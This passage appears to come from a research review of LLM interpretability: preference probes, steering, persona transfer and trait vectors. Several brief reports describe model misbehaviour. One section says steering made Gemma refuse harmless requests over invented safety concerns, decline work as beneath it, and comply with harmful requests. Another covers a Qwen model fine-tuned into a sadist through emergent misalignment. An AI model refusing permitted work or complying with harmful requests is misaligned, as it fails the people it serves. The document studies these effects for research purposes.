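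They also edited the record of finished episodes. In Qwen3-4B, they replayed the same moves but swapped good announcements for bad ones and vice versa. This removed the average difference between good and bad readings and slightly reversed it. Swapping the sentence about where the wind had carried the model removed only 18% of the difference. This contrast is less striking given that the announcement was the only sentence that named the outcome. The landing sentence gave only coordinates, and these episodes had no score report.

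History dependence complicates any comparison with fitted scores, because two tasks with the same utility could have different readings if the model learned about them in different ways. The preference vector might not have this problem, since Gilg and colleagues trained it on choices between tasks, but nobody appears to have run a twin test on it.

### Steering and removal in the maze

Li and colleagues measured how far a bad announcement normally moved the activations along the direction, and used that distance as the size of the push. In episodes without an announcement, this push changed 3.8% of Qwen3-4B's moves, compared with at most 1% for each of eight control directions. Pushes three and six times as large changed about 21% and 50% of moves.

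So the direction can steer the model. But the announcement itself changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, and reproducing its natural effect along this one direction accounts for less than a tenth of that. Even a push of natural size doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses the direction, because *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that copying readings between natural examples can also activate a dormant pathway.

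For the removal test, Li and colleagues compared episodes with good and bad announcements. Qwen3-4B's moves differed between the two on 31.3% of the turns before the wind. Deleting the direction reduced this only to 30.3%, and deleting a random direction left it at 31.4%. Deleting the direction at three layers had hardly more effect. The model's response to the announcement evidently doesn't depend on this direction, at least at those layers. It might depend on the direction at other layers or at earlier tokens, since the test deleted it only at the token where the model was about to move.

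Deleting the direction did change 8.2% of individual moves, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction. Gilg and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma-3-27B, where the random directions had more effect. The direction therefore has some effect on how Qwen3-4B moves but contributes little to distinguishing good news from bad.

A result from Gemma-3-4B may help explain the odd result in its larger relative. In Gemma-3-4B, the reading along the direction included a large constant part that did not depend on the announcement, and deleting the whole reading changed roughly half of the moves. When Li and colleagues instead reset the reading to its average in unannounced episodes, the difference between good and bad announcements fell from about 0.51 to 0.45. Doing the same with a random direction left the difference near 0.51. Gilg and colleagues deleted whole components, including any constant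 part. If some of their random directions had large constant readings, the damage might have come from losing those constants rather than information about the tasks.

### After training in the maze

A model's dependence on a direction can also change with training. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* that their maze training draws on an existing representation of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Li and colleagues repeated the maze training on Qwen3-4B and reran all of their own tests.

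| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves changed by steering of natural size | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Reduction in the effect of the announcement after removal at three layers | 2% | 19% |
| Direction's share of the explained variance in future reward | 3% | 38% |
| Accuracy retained from announced to unannounced episodes | 24% | 40% |

The trained model depended more on the direction, although steering along it had less effect. Judging dependence by steering alone would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion. Steering had less effect partly because the trained model's moves were more fixed. Twins with the same outcome made identical moves throughout in 68% of cases, up from 30%, so there were fewer close decisions that a small push could change.

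This also affects the 19%. The good and bad announcements led to more similar behavior after training, so the same absolute reduction would be a larger percentage. But the absolute reduction also grew, from 0.004 to 0.022 on a scale where 1 means completely different moves. The direction still depended on history. Swapping the announcements removed 70% of the difference between good and bad readings.

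These results all come from one training run. In another run with different settings, the direction's share of the explained variance in future reward rose only to 9%, and Li and colleagues report no removal test for that run. Their results make it plausible that training on rewards can make a model start using a direction it already contains. It is an open question whether ordinary chatbot training does this for preferences between tasks.

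### Refitting the scores after removal

Researchers estimate a preference factor from choices made without steering, so saying that a direction carries the factor is a claim about how the model normally chooses. Removing the direction tests this claim more directly than steering does. Taken at face value, the result in Gemma-3-27B best fits the idea that the preference vector tracks a correlated property. A common core or a common scale is still possible if the network also contains the same information elsewhere.

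Counting unchanged choices is a crude test, though. Suppose removing the direction halves every utility, so that a gap of 4 between two tasks shrinks to 2. If the noise on each task's utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model's chance of choosing the better task falls from 99.8% to 92%. It would still choose that task in at least two of three runs 98% of the time. If most of the pairs had wide gaps, removal could have weakened Gemma's preferences considerably without changing the agreement rate much.

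Researchers could detect this by deleting the preference vector, then the next direction that predicts utilities, and so on, refitting the utilities after each deletion with the noise fixed at its original level. If these directions jointly carry the factor, the utilities should move closer together, more so for personas with larger loadings. If they carry harmlessness, only the gap between harmful and benign tasks should close. Deleting the control directions would need to remove as much from the activations as deleting the real ones, and constant readings would need to stay in place.

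## Does one direction serve every persona?

In Gemma-3-27B, a preference vector found while the model plays the default assistant also works for other personas, though less well. It predicts some of their choices, and steering along it can reverse most of them. In Qwen-3.5-122B, such a vector failed to predict the choices of a persona created by fine-tuning.

### Personas with different tastes

Gilg and colleagues needed personas with different preferences to test transfer. If every persona liked the same tasks, the assistant's probe would predict all their choices even if the model used a separate mechanism for each persona. They grouped the prompted personas described earlier by their utilities and chose one from each group, treating two personas as redundant if their utilities correlated above 0.75.

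The final six personas were a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadist named Damien Kross (the "evil" persona), and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. Their fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks match their prompts. For example, the mathematician ranks a story about a dog and a cat becoming best friends near the bottom. The contrarian dislikes giving three tips for staying organized but likes explaining what would happen if a small cube spun eight billion times a minute next to a street. One of the slacker's favorite tasks is saying whether sharks are mammals.

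Correlations between the personas' utilities ranged from −0.27, between the slacker and the evil persona, to 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist. The assistant seems a reasonable point of comparison even though it has no persona prompt. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma "You are a helpful assistant", its utilities for 200 tasks correlated at 0.975 with the unprompted ones.

### Predicting another persona's choices

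If the assistant's probe tracked only the assistant's preferences, it should predict another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. That baseline correlation is −0.146 for the evil persona, but when the probe was applied to activations recorded under the evil prompt, its predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243.

A probe whose readings never changed with the persona could, in principle, still beat the baseline. The probe correlates with the assistant's utilities at 0.87, and its errors might happen to follow the evil persona's utilities. Given these correlations, fixed readings could correlate with the evil persona's utilities at +0.37 at most. To reach +0.243, the probe's errors would have to correlate at 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's utilities that the assistant's utilities don't predict. That is unlikely, since some of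 those errors are noise.

A correlation of 0.243 explains only 6% of the variance, and its sign may depend on details of the method. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the assistant's probe scored −0.16 on a sadist with the same name and a similar description. That experiment used a neighboring layer, a different token and different tasks, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. A probe trained on another villain scored 0.68 on the same sadist, so a direction from another persona could predict this sadist's utilities well even though the assistant's direction didn't.

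Gilg and colleagues then trained a probe on each of the seven personas, including the assistant, and tested it on the other six. All 42 combinations beat their baselines, with a mean correlation of about 0.44. The contrarian's probe transferred best, although it predicted its own persona least accurately. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own persona and the worst on others. This may be because the slacker's preferences depend mostly on effort, which is easy to read from a task but reveals little about the other personas' preferences.

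Training on four personas instead of one, with the total held at 2,000 tasks, raised the mean correlation on a persona left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71. So there is probably a direction that serves all the personas better than the assistant's own direction does.

### Harmful tasks under the evil persona

Comparing the same tasks under two personas gives more direct evidence that the readings change. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign rewrites on the same topics. For each request, they filled in a response that carried it out and read the preference vector at the end of the response. The table shows Gemma's average reading for harmful tasks minus its average for benign ones.

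| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector gave the harmful tasks higher scores. The encoder's scores didn't reverse, even though its input was the same conversations, including the persona prompt, so a good general summary of the text wasn't enough to produce the change. Aura's prompt narrowed the gap without reversing it, so not every persona prompt produces the reversal.

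But this was the only one of the four settings in which the gap between harmful and harmless tasks reversed. At the end of the user's message in both models, and at the end of the response in Qwen, the gap shrank toward zero but harmful tasks still scored lower. The correlation of +0.243 was measured at the end of the user's message in Gemma. The vector doesn't reflect the evil persona's most distinctive preference, for harmful tasks, at that token, so the correlation probably comes from other differences between tasks.

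Results on other subjects were also mixed. The pathological liar prompt almost completely reversed Gemma's gap between true and false statements, to −1.84 standard deviations, but the changes in Qwen were smaller. With political statements, Qwen's readings reversed between a Democratic and a Republican persona. Gemma's readings separated the two sides strongly under the Democratic persona and hardly at all under the Republican one.

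### Steering the other personas

The assistant's vector steered all six personas in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues pushed two tasks in opposite directions at layer 23, as they had for the assistant. On average, the personas chose the steered task about 5% of the time at the most negative steering strength and 95% at the most positive. For individual personas, the difference ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points.

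This effect is large, but a common scale and a common core that each persona adjusts could explain it equally well. Pushing a single task is more informative. In pairs of benign tasks, pushing one task up had little effect on the assistant's choices, but under the evil persona the same push raised the task's chance of being chosen to above 70%. This fits the suggested ceiling on popular tasks, since the evil persona dislikes benign tasks and its preference for them has more room to rise.

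Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma while it answered open-ended questions, and had another model rate how evil the answers were. Steering at 3% strength raised the average rating from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil persona, but under the assistant persona the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every strength, so the vector doesn't encode evil independently of the persona.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active. It might instead remove the model's reluctance to play the persona. They used questions about the model itself, which should give it nothing to refuse. But in their example, unsteered Gemma declined to play a sadist when asked about the meaning of life, while steered Gemma played one. Some of the rise in the ratings could come from the model refusing less often.

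### What a probe keeps from its own persona

A probe applied to a new persona still mostly reflects the old one. Gilg and colleagues took the 30 combinations that leave out the assistant and compared each probe's predictions with three sets of utilities:

| Utilities compared with the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Persona the probe was trained on | 0.67 |
| Persona whose activations it read | 0.43 |
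| Assistant | 0.38 |

Controlling for the utilities of the persona whose activations the probe read left the first figure at 0.67 and lowered the third to 0.29.

When a typical probe trained on the mathematician is applied to the strategist, its scores match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the strategist's. Much of the score probably reflects content that stays the same whichever persona is choosing, such as whether a task asks for a proof. Only part of the score follows the current persona's preferences, whereas all of it would if the personas shared a common scale.

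After Gilg and colleagues controlled for both personas in each combination, what remained of the predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the assistant's, so the predictions showed no particular bias toward the assistant.

More than one direction helps predict utilities across personas. Gilg and colleagues tested the directions of the first three probes from their deletion experiment under about twenty persona prompts. The first direction predicted utilities with a median correlation of 0.58 and the second with 0.55. The third averaged about 0.50 on personas with positive interests but only 0.16 on prompts that reversed the model's usual preferences.

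The second direction's success is puzzling, because the directions left after the first deletion predict utilities poorly on unseen topics. Gilg and colleagues think these directions encode details of particular topics. If such a direction can reach 0.55 under persona prompts, the first direction's 0.58 is weaker evidence of a shared representation of preference than it appears.

### Different weights, similar readings

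The seven probes have very different weights. The average cosine between them is 0.09, the highest is 0.31, and the slacker's probe is nearly perpendicular to all the others. Even so, the probes can partly substitute for one another.

This is possible because a cosine treats every dimension alike, while a probe's readings depend mostly on the dimensions where activations vary. The correlation between the readings of two probes on the same activations is

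correlation of readings = w₁ᵀCw₂ / √(w₁ᵀCw₁ × w₂ᵀCw₂)

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The term w₁ᵀCw₁ is the variance of the first probe's readings, and w₁ᵀCw₂ is the covariance between the two sets of readings.

Suppose an activation has two independent entries with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. But the correlation between their readings is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = +0.83, because their weights differ only on the second entry, which varies much less than the first.

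Researchers call this measure the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used it to compare probes trained to detect truth in different domains. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied along fewer than 100 of them. The measure accounted for 98% of the variance in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to more models and concepts. They also proved that the relation is nearly linear when the two classes are equally common and the probe's readings are normally distributed.

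Gilg and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low cosines, which is reasonable but may be incomplete. In the later part of the network, the assistant's probes from neighboring layers have cosines of at least 0.8 with each other. Changing the persona alters a probe's weights far more than moving to a neighboring layer, which suggests the low cosines partly reflect a real difference between personas. Similar readings also wouldn't prove that the probes share a preference feature, because the first entry in the example could be the task's topic.

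### Personas created by fine-tuning

Gilg and colleagues tested personas created by prompting and by fine-tuning, which, unlike prompting, changes the network's weights. The results for the fine-tuned personas were conflicting.

The favorable result came from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven versions of it that other researchers had trained to adopt personas, such as a sarcastic, remorseful or poetic one. A probe trained on the original model beat the baseline for all eleven. One version had learned to hide malice in advice that looks helpful. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's utilities and 0.25 with the probe's predictions. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because Gilg and colleagues report the best of five layers for each persona.

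The evidence against a shared direction came from a Qwen-3.5-122B model trained on 1,485 examples to be a sadist. It chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs and kept nearly all its ability in math and general knowledge. A new probe trained on the sadist predicted its utilities at 0.71, so its preferences could be read from its activations. But the assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at only −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at +0.05.

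These near-zero figures could still beat the baseline that Gilg and colleagues used for the other personas, which is the correlation between the persona's utilities and the assistant's. The sadist's favorite topics are roughly the reverse of the assistant's. If their utilities correlate at −0.4, for example, then −0.10 is an improvement on the baseline, even though the predictions are useless in practice.

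The failure might also have little to do with fine-tuning. The successful tests used prompted personas in Gemma, while the sadist was a fine-tuned Qwen, so either the model or the training could explain the different result. Testing a prompted sadist on ordinary Qwen would separate these two explanations.

Another possibility is that this kind of training rotates the relevant direction. Half of the sadist's examples came from work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model broadly malicious. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that such training rotated the truth direction in Llama-3.3-70B, so that the new and original directions had a cosine of 0.58. The original truth probe still detected the change in what the model represented as true, so a rotation of that size would not necessarily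 reduce transfer to zero.

Gilg and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims. In the abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference, they described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the latest version, they claim only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas they tested.

### Preference or compliance?

Two earlier results are evidence against the objection that the preference vector tracks compliance with the persona prompt. Steering makes the evil persona choose benign tasks, and the probe tracks the model's choices when conflicting instructions don't determine them.

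Gilg and colleagues also separated the persona prompt from the choice. They gave the evil prompt in one message, had the model answer "Understood.", and offered the two tasks in the next message. Steering then moved the chance of choosing the steered task from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when everything was in one message. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the prompt being right next to the tasks, but the model could still be complying with the earlier message.

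Steering the assistant, which has no persona prompt, gives better evidence that the vector represents more than obedience. At a strength of −5%, Gemma refused harmless requests and cited invented safety concerns. At +5%, it turned down some work as beneath it. Asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it answered 0 at one end and 12 at the other. Steering toward obedience alone shouldn't make a model refuse work as beneath it. But the same positive steering also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so the vector does affect obedience in some situations.

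Gilg and colleagues also point out that they trained the vector without a persona prompt, though they grant that a compliance feature could still correlate with the assistant's preferences. The strongest evidence against a compliance explanation comes from the fine-tuned Llama characters, which had no persona prompt for the probe to track. That experiment tested only prediction, so a natural next step would be to steer those characters with the original model's vector.

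A subtler version of the objection is that the vector could still mark the task that best fits the character the model is playing, whether a prompt or training established that character. Under the persona selection model, this may not be an alternative to preference, since what a character wants is nearly the same as what it would be in character to choose.

### Roles that change during a conversation

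A persona can also change without a persona prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-3-27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked yes-or-no questions, filled in each possible answer, and found a direction that separated factual answers from false ones. When they then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the readings along this direction reversed, as did those along a similar direction for ethics.

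The direction might have tracked which answer the situation called for instead of which was true. To reduce this problem, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new direction on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to identify the true answer in both. Its readings still changed during longer conversations. After a conversation in which the model talked about chakras and ended up calling itself a god, the readings for questions about chakras reversed. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

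The change seems to come from the role Gemma plays more than from the subject of the conversation. In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect. Replaying a conversation written by another model was enough to produce the change. As in the maze study, the readings depended on the earlier context.

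The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering Gemma along one direction made it more likely to answer yes at the start of a conversation, but more likely to answer no after the chakra conversation. After a conversation about consciousness, steering still made yes more likely. The preference vector didn't reverse under any of the six personas, but each persona was set by a paragraph of instructions, which may be a milder test than a long conversation.

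Sturgeon and colleagues found much less change when models played historical figures. They tested false statements that the person would have believed, such as Darwin's likely view that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled truth readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on in-character answers raised the readings for these false beliefs by only 0.05, and prompting also had little effect. Emergent misalignment raised the readings for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

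Reading the statement in the model's own message instead of the user's didn't change their result much, so the choice of token doesn't easily explain the disagreement with Lampinen and colleagues. The studies used different models, and a prompt that names a character may affect a model differently from a conversation that gradually draws it into a role. For now, researchers need to check whether a direction keeps its meaning in each kind of role-play.

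### Distance from the assistant

If a model drifts out of the assistant persona, a researcher may unknowingly read the assistant's preference vector in a different persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect this drift. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the default assistant. The resulting direction tracks how close the model is to its default persona.

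This direction resembles the main axis of variation among the roles, on which the assistant sits near one extreme. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace. The models stayed close to the assistant in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away when a simulated user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their nature. The latest user message largely predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis.

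The axis doesn't show what the new persona wants, though. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Researchers therefore can't use distance from the assistant to determine a persona's loading on a preference factor, but they can use it as a sign that the loading may have changed and that the utilities need fitting again.

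## Do trait vectors change what a model chooses or only what it says about itself?

Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking change how a language model answers questionnaires but not how it plays games of chance. A similar direction for altruism does change how much money a model gives away.

These studies concern respondent scores, not the option scores that the preference vector predicts. A respondent score can come from a model's choices or from what it says about itself (self-report). Questionnaires take far fewer resources to run than games, so researchers want to know whether the two methods give the same score.

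### Nine directions for one trait

Kocielnik and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B along nine directions meant to capture risk-taking. They built the directions from four kinds of material. Task instructions told the model to take or avoid risk in a particular game. Risk descriptions portrayed a person who, for example, seeks thrills or goes skydiving without hesitation. Big Five profiles described traits that go with risk-taking in people, such as being outgoing, careless and calm, without mentioning risk. The fourth kind was the model's own choices, with no descriptions. They ranked versions of a game by how far the model chose to go in each, and contrasted its activations on the high-ranked and low-ranked versions.

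In the card game, the model sees how many of 32 cards are loss cards and what it stands to gain or lose, then says how many cards it would turn over. In the balloon game, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the model loses the money. The behavioral score is the log-odds that the model goes past half the maximum. One questionnaire is a 44-item personality inventory that never mentions risk, and the other asks how likely the model would be to do each of 30 risky things.

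Kocielnik and colleagues pushed each model both ways along each direction and measured the swing between the two results. They did the same with eight random directions per model. An effect counted only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing. The table gives median effects in those standard deviations.

| Source of the directions | Effect on games | Effect on questionnaires |
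|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The two kinds of trait description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations with games. Directions from the model's own choices passed it in all 16 combinations with games. Task instructions passed it in 24 of 32 combinations with questionnaires and 11 of 16 with games.

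Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The models rarely answered the balloon question with a bare number, so its score is based on about 4% of the probability they gave to possible next words. On the risk questionnaire, the models that random directions moved most were not the ones that real directions moved most, so the 33.4 is hard to interpret. However, the difference between games and questionnaires also appears in raw log-odds.

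Repeated wording doesn't explain why trait descriptions moved the questionnaires. Big Five profiles that don't mention risk moved the risk questionnaire by 8.8, and risk descriptions moved the personality inventory by 7.1, although none of its items mentions risk.

Stronger steering didn't make the models' choices in the games match what they said about themselves. At up to eight times the original strength, the average effect of trait descriptions on the games never exceeded 1.3, and some descriptions made Qwen more cautious with cards. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the same texts as prompts, which typically had about eleven times the effect of steering. Even then, changes in the games made up only about 15% of the combined change for trait descriptions, so weak steering alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

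Interventions inside the network can move the two outputs together or apart.

### What the directions carry

Steering vectors built from task instructions seemed to connect what the model says about itself with what it chooses, but an instruction to "flip as many cards as possible" also involves a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface cues, such as large quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the steering vectors. The vectors from task instructions then kept 32% of their effect on the games, while those from the model's own choices kept 74%. The 32% may understate the effect of task instructions, because taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards, so removing large quantities could also remove part of the intended behavior.

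Directions from the model's own choices have a different weakness, because they might represent good odds rather than an appetite for risk. They contrast boards where the model turns over many cards with boards where it turns over few, and a model presumably turns over more when there are few loss cards or large gains. If the directions do represent good odds, they are closer to option scores than to respondent scores. Even a cautious person would turn over more cards after hearing that the odds are good, but would have no reason to answer a personality questionnaire differently. Researchers could check which one the directions represent by keeping the board the same and contrasting personas that turn over different numbers of cards.

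These directions retained only 7% of their effect in the other game, although even a general sense of good odds should carry over from one game to another. For example, one direction built from the balloon game changed the log-odds of bold play by 1.63 there and by 0.03 in the card game. The weak transfer may partly reflect where Kocielnik and colleagues recorded the activations. They recorded these at the point where the model decides in that particular game, but recorded those for most of the trait descriptions over unrelated text. The experiment with prompts answers this objection for trait descriptions and task instructions, because a prompt involves no recorded activations, but a model's own choices have no equivalent prompt.

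The directions that move the games are nearly perpendicular to those that move the questionnaires. A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, as it was for the probes from different personas, so Kocielnik and colleagues also split each steering vector into two parts:

v = part shared with directions for the other output + remainder

When they steered with the remainder alone, directions from task instructions kept 97% of their effect on the games and 102% on the questionnaires. Directions from the model's own choices kept 92% of their effect on the games. The directions that change one output therefore contain almost nothing that changes the other.

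Vectors that enter the network separately can still depend on the same later processing. When Kocielnik and colleagues deleted other directions for the same output from the activations at every layer, the remaining effects fell to between 32% and 61% of their original size. For questionnaires, part of that shared processing may just be the steps that produce a rating.

Kocielnik and colleagues added every vector in the middle layers of the network. Directions from the model's own choices had very large effects on the games when added there, so steering at those layers can change what the model chooses. Trait descriptions might still affect choices through other layers.

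*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also found little connection from behavior to self-report. The paper tested whether steering models along a direction derived from a particular behavior made them name that behavior more often when asked about themselves. They named it 25 percentage points more often for one behavior, labeled "German-cities", but no more often for two others, including telling obvious lies.

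### Questionnaires and choices as sources of a factor

Suppose a researcher steers one model by varying amounts along a direction built from trait descriptions, and treats each steered version as a respondent. The two questionnaire scores would rise and fall together, so a factor analysis would find a strong common factor. The direction would predict scores on that factor, and steering would change them. The factor and the direction would therefore match, but neither would be evidence of how the model plays cards.

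The games might not produce a common factor at all. Suppose the researcher steers independently along a direction from the card game and one from the balloon game, by amounts c and b that each have a variance of 1. If 7% of each effect carries over to the other game with the same sign, the scores are

card score = c + 0.07b

balloon score = b + 0.07c

and their correlation is 0.14 / 1.0049, or about 0.14. Boldness in one game would explain only 2% of the variance in the other.

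A factor estimated from questionnaires can therefore be treated only as a measure of self-description until someone shows that it predicts choices. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study by Frey and colleagues that found a similar split in people. Questionnaires about risk agreed with each other, but behavioral tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with one another. Noisy behavior could explain those weak correlations in people, but random variation between trials can't explain the split in models, because their scores come directly from the probabilities of their answers.

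Some reports are much closer to choices than answers to a personality questionnaire are. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, a new random gamble replaced the one the model rejected. Gambles the model preferred were kept more often, so the record of chosen gambles shows how strongly it favors each kind. Zhu and colleagues then fitted these preferences to the model's activations as it processed each gamble, and used the resulting weights as a steering vector.

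A second vector was made in the same way from the model's answers about how much it would pay for each gamble. The entries of the two vectors correlated at −0.63 in the first layer but at 0.64 by layer 41, near the end of the network. Both vectors changed the model's choices between a gamble and a sure amount. A third vector, which contrasted words like "danger" and "hazard" with words like "safety" and "caution", had little effect on those choices.

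What a model said it would pay gave a direction fairly similar to the one from its choices, while general vocabulary about risk did not steer choices well. This may be because naming a price requires evaluating a particular option, whereas the risk vocabulary describes a general trait. If so, a researcher who can't collect choices would do better to ask a model about specific options than to give it a personality test.

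The vector from choices also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real activities are, such as bungee jumping. These ratings describe activities, not the model itself, so this result may not conflict with the weak effect of choice-based directions on self-report in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues. Steering at the end of the prompt can also change a rating without changing the judgment behind it. The largest effects on ratings and choices came from different interventions, at layer 8 for ratings and layer 39 for choices.

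### Altruism and forgiveness in games

The evidence that trait vectors change choices is stronger for altruism. *Persona Vectors in Games* derived an altruism vector from altruistic and selfish answers to 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. The vector's effect was clearest in the Dictator Game, where Qwen2.5-7B receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. The model gave an average of $15 without steering and $55 with three times the vector added.

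Qwen2.5-7B is also one of the four models whose play in games of chance didn't change with trait descriptions. The results may differ because the dilemmas and the game both involve deciding whether to give something up for someone else. A description of a thrill-seeker has less in common with a decision about how many cards to turn over.

Steering away from altruism did not work as well. It made the model slightly more selfish up to a strength of −2, but beyond that the model offered more money in two of the games. The unsteered model gave only $15, so it had little room to become more selfish, but that can't explain why its offers increased. Altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction.

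The study also measured what the model said separately from what it chose. A second language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the trait. In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. The strongest steering toward altruism tripled the ratings but raised the payment by only 50%.

Steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's text rate as more forgiving in every game, but made its choices less forgiving in several. In a game where another player had betrayed its trust, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent small amounts, around $30. The unsteered model more often sympathized with the other player's difficulties and focused on what it might gain by investing.

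Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that a vector derived from one game can steer a model in other games. They gave Llama-3.1-8B two prompts for the Dictator Game that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". To find the features that differed between the prompts, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They combined the differing features into a steering vector.

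In the Trust Game, where an investor hands money to another player and hopes to get some back, the unsteered model invested 16.4% of its money. Steering toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. The same vector hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical trick questions, so it doesn't just make the model give larger numbers.

This transfer is much better than the 7% for risk-taking, and it occurred in a model that Kocielnik and colleagues also tested. The games are more alike, though, since in most of them the player decides what share of a sum to hand over. The vector may also represent something narrower than altruism. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Steering toward generosity raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A generous player should accept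 less, so a preference for equal shares would explain this result better.

### Saying what one would do

Personality studies usually test steering on written answers rather than on questionnaire ratings or choices with consequences. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) studied the Big Five traits in 14 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait they generated 1,000 short statements, such as "I like to see the best in others", half expressing the trait and half its opposite. They recorded the model's activations as it gave each statement in answer to "Tell me about yourself", then took the difference between the average activations for the two halves.

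They tested these vectors with a 120-item questionnaire and with open-ended situations. In one situation, the model reads about children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog and has to say what it would do. Another language model graded the answers. In 11 of the 14 models, steering changed the written answers 3.6 to 16.4% more than an established method of prompting for personality did.

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) had earlier found prompting more effective than trait vectors. Blas and colleagues built their vectors in largely the same way but searched more widely for the best steering strength, increasing it until the text stopped being fluent. They also measured strength relative to the distance between the two groups of statements, so strengths can be compared across layers. Earlier failures to steer a trait may therefore have come from too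 limited a search for the best strength.

The vectors affected questionnaire answers differently from written answers. Blas and colleagues compared six ways of making a vector. The method based on self-descriptions had the strongest effect, or tied for it, in 89.5% of comparisons on written answers but only 47.3% on the questionnaire. Its effects on written answers usually peaked in the middle layers, while its effects on questionnaire answers showed no clear pattern across layers.

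Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a larger gap for emotions in Llama-3.1-8B. With one vector added at every layer, 72.7% of the open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion, but the model chose that emotion in only 1.7% of multiple-choice questions about its own state. With a different vector, added at two middle layers, the figures were 74.5% and 98.6%. A vector can therefore affect one kind of self-report much more than another, and the multiple-choice questions alone would not have shown most of the first vector's effect.

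Answers about the dog are also self-reports. Steering toward agreeableness may make a model say it would step in, but the model gives up nothing by saying so. To find out whether the model's preferences changed, researchers would have to offer it a choice between helping and something else it favors.

### Stable vectors that barely steer

A trait vector can measure a trait reliably but have little influence on behavior. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) made vectors for six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. The model answered the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the other roles' fields. For each question, they subtracted the model's activations under its default prompt from its activations in the role, so that the vector would capture the role and not the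 subject of the question.

They repeated this 30 times for each role in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, vectors for the same role had average cosines of about 0.9 or more, and every vector was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other role. In Llama, even the vectors for the corporate lawyer and the professor of corporate law were 37 degrees apart. The main exception was the cashier in Llama, whose vectors from unrelated questions often resembled those of another role.

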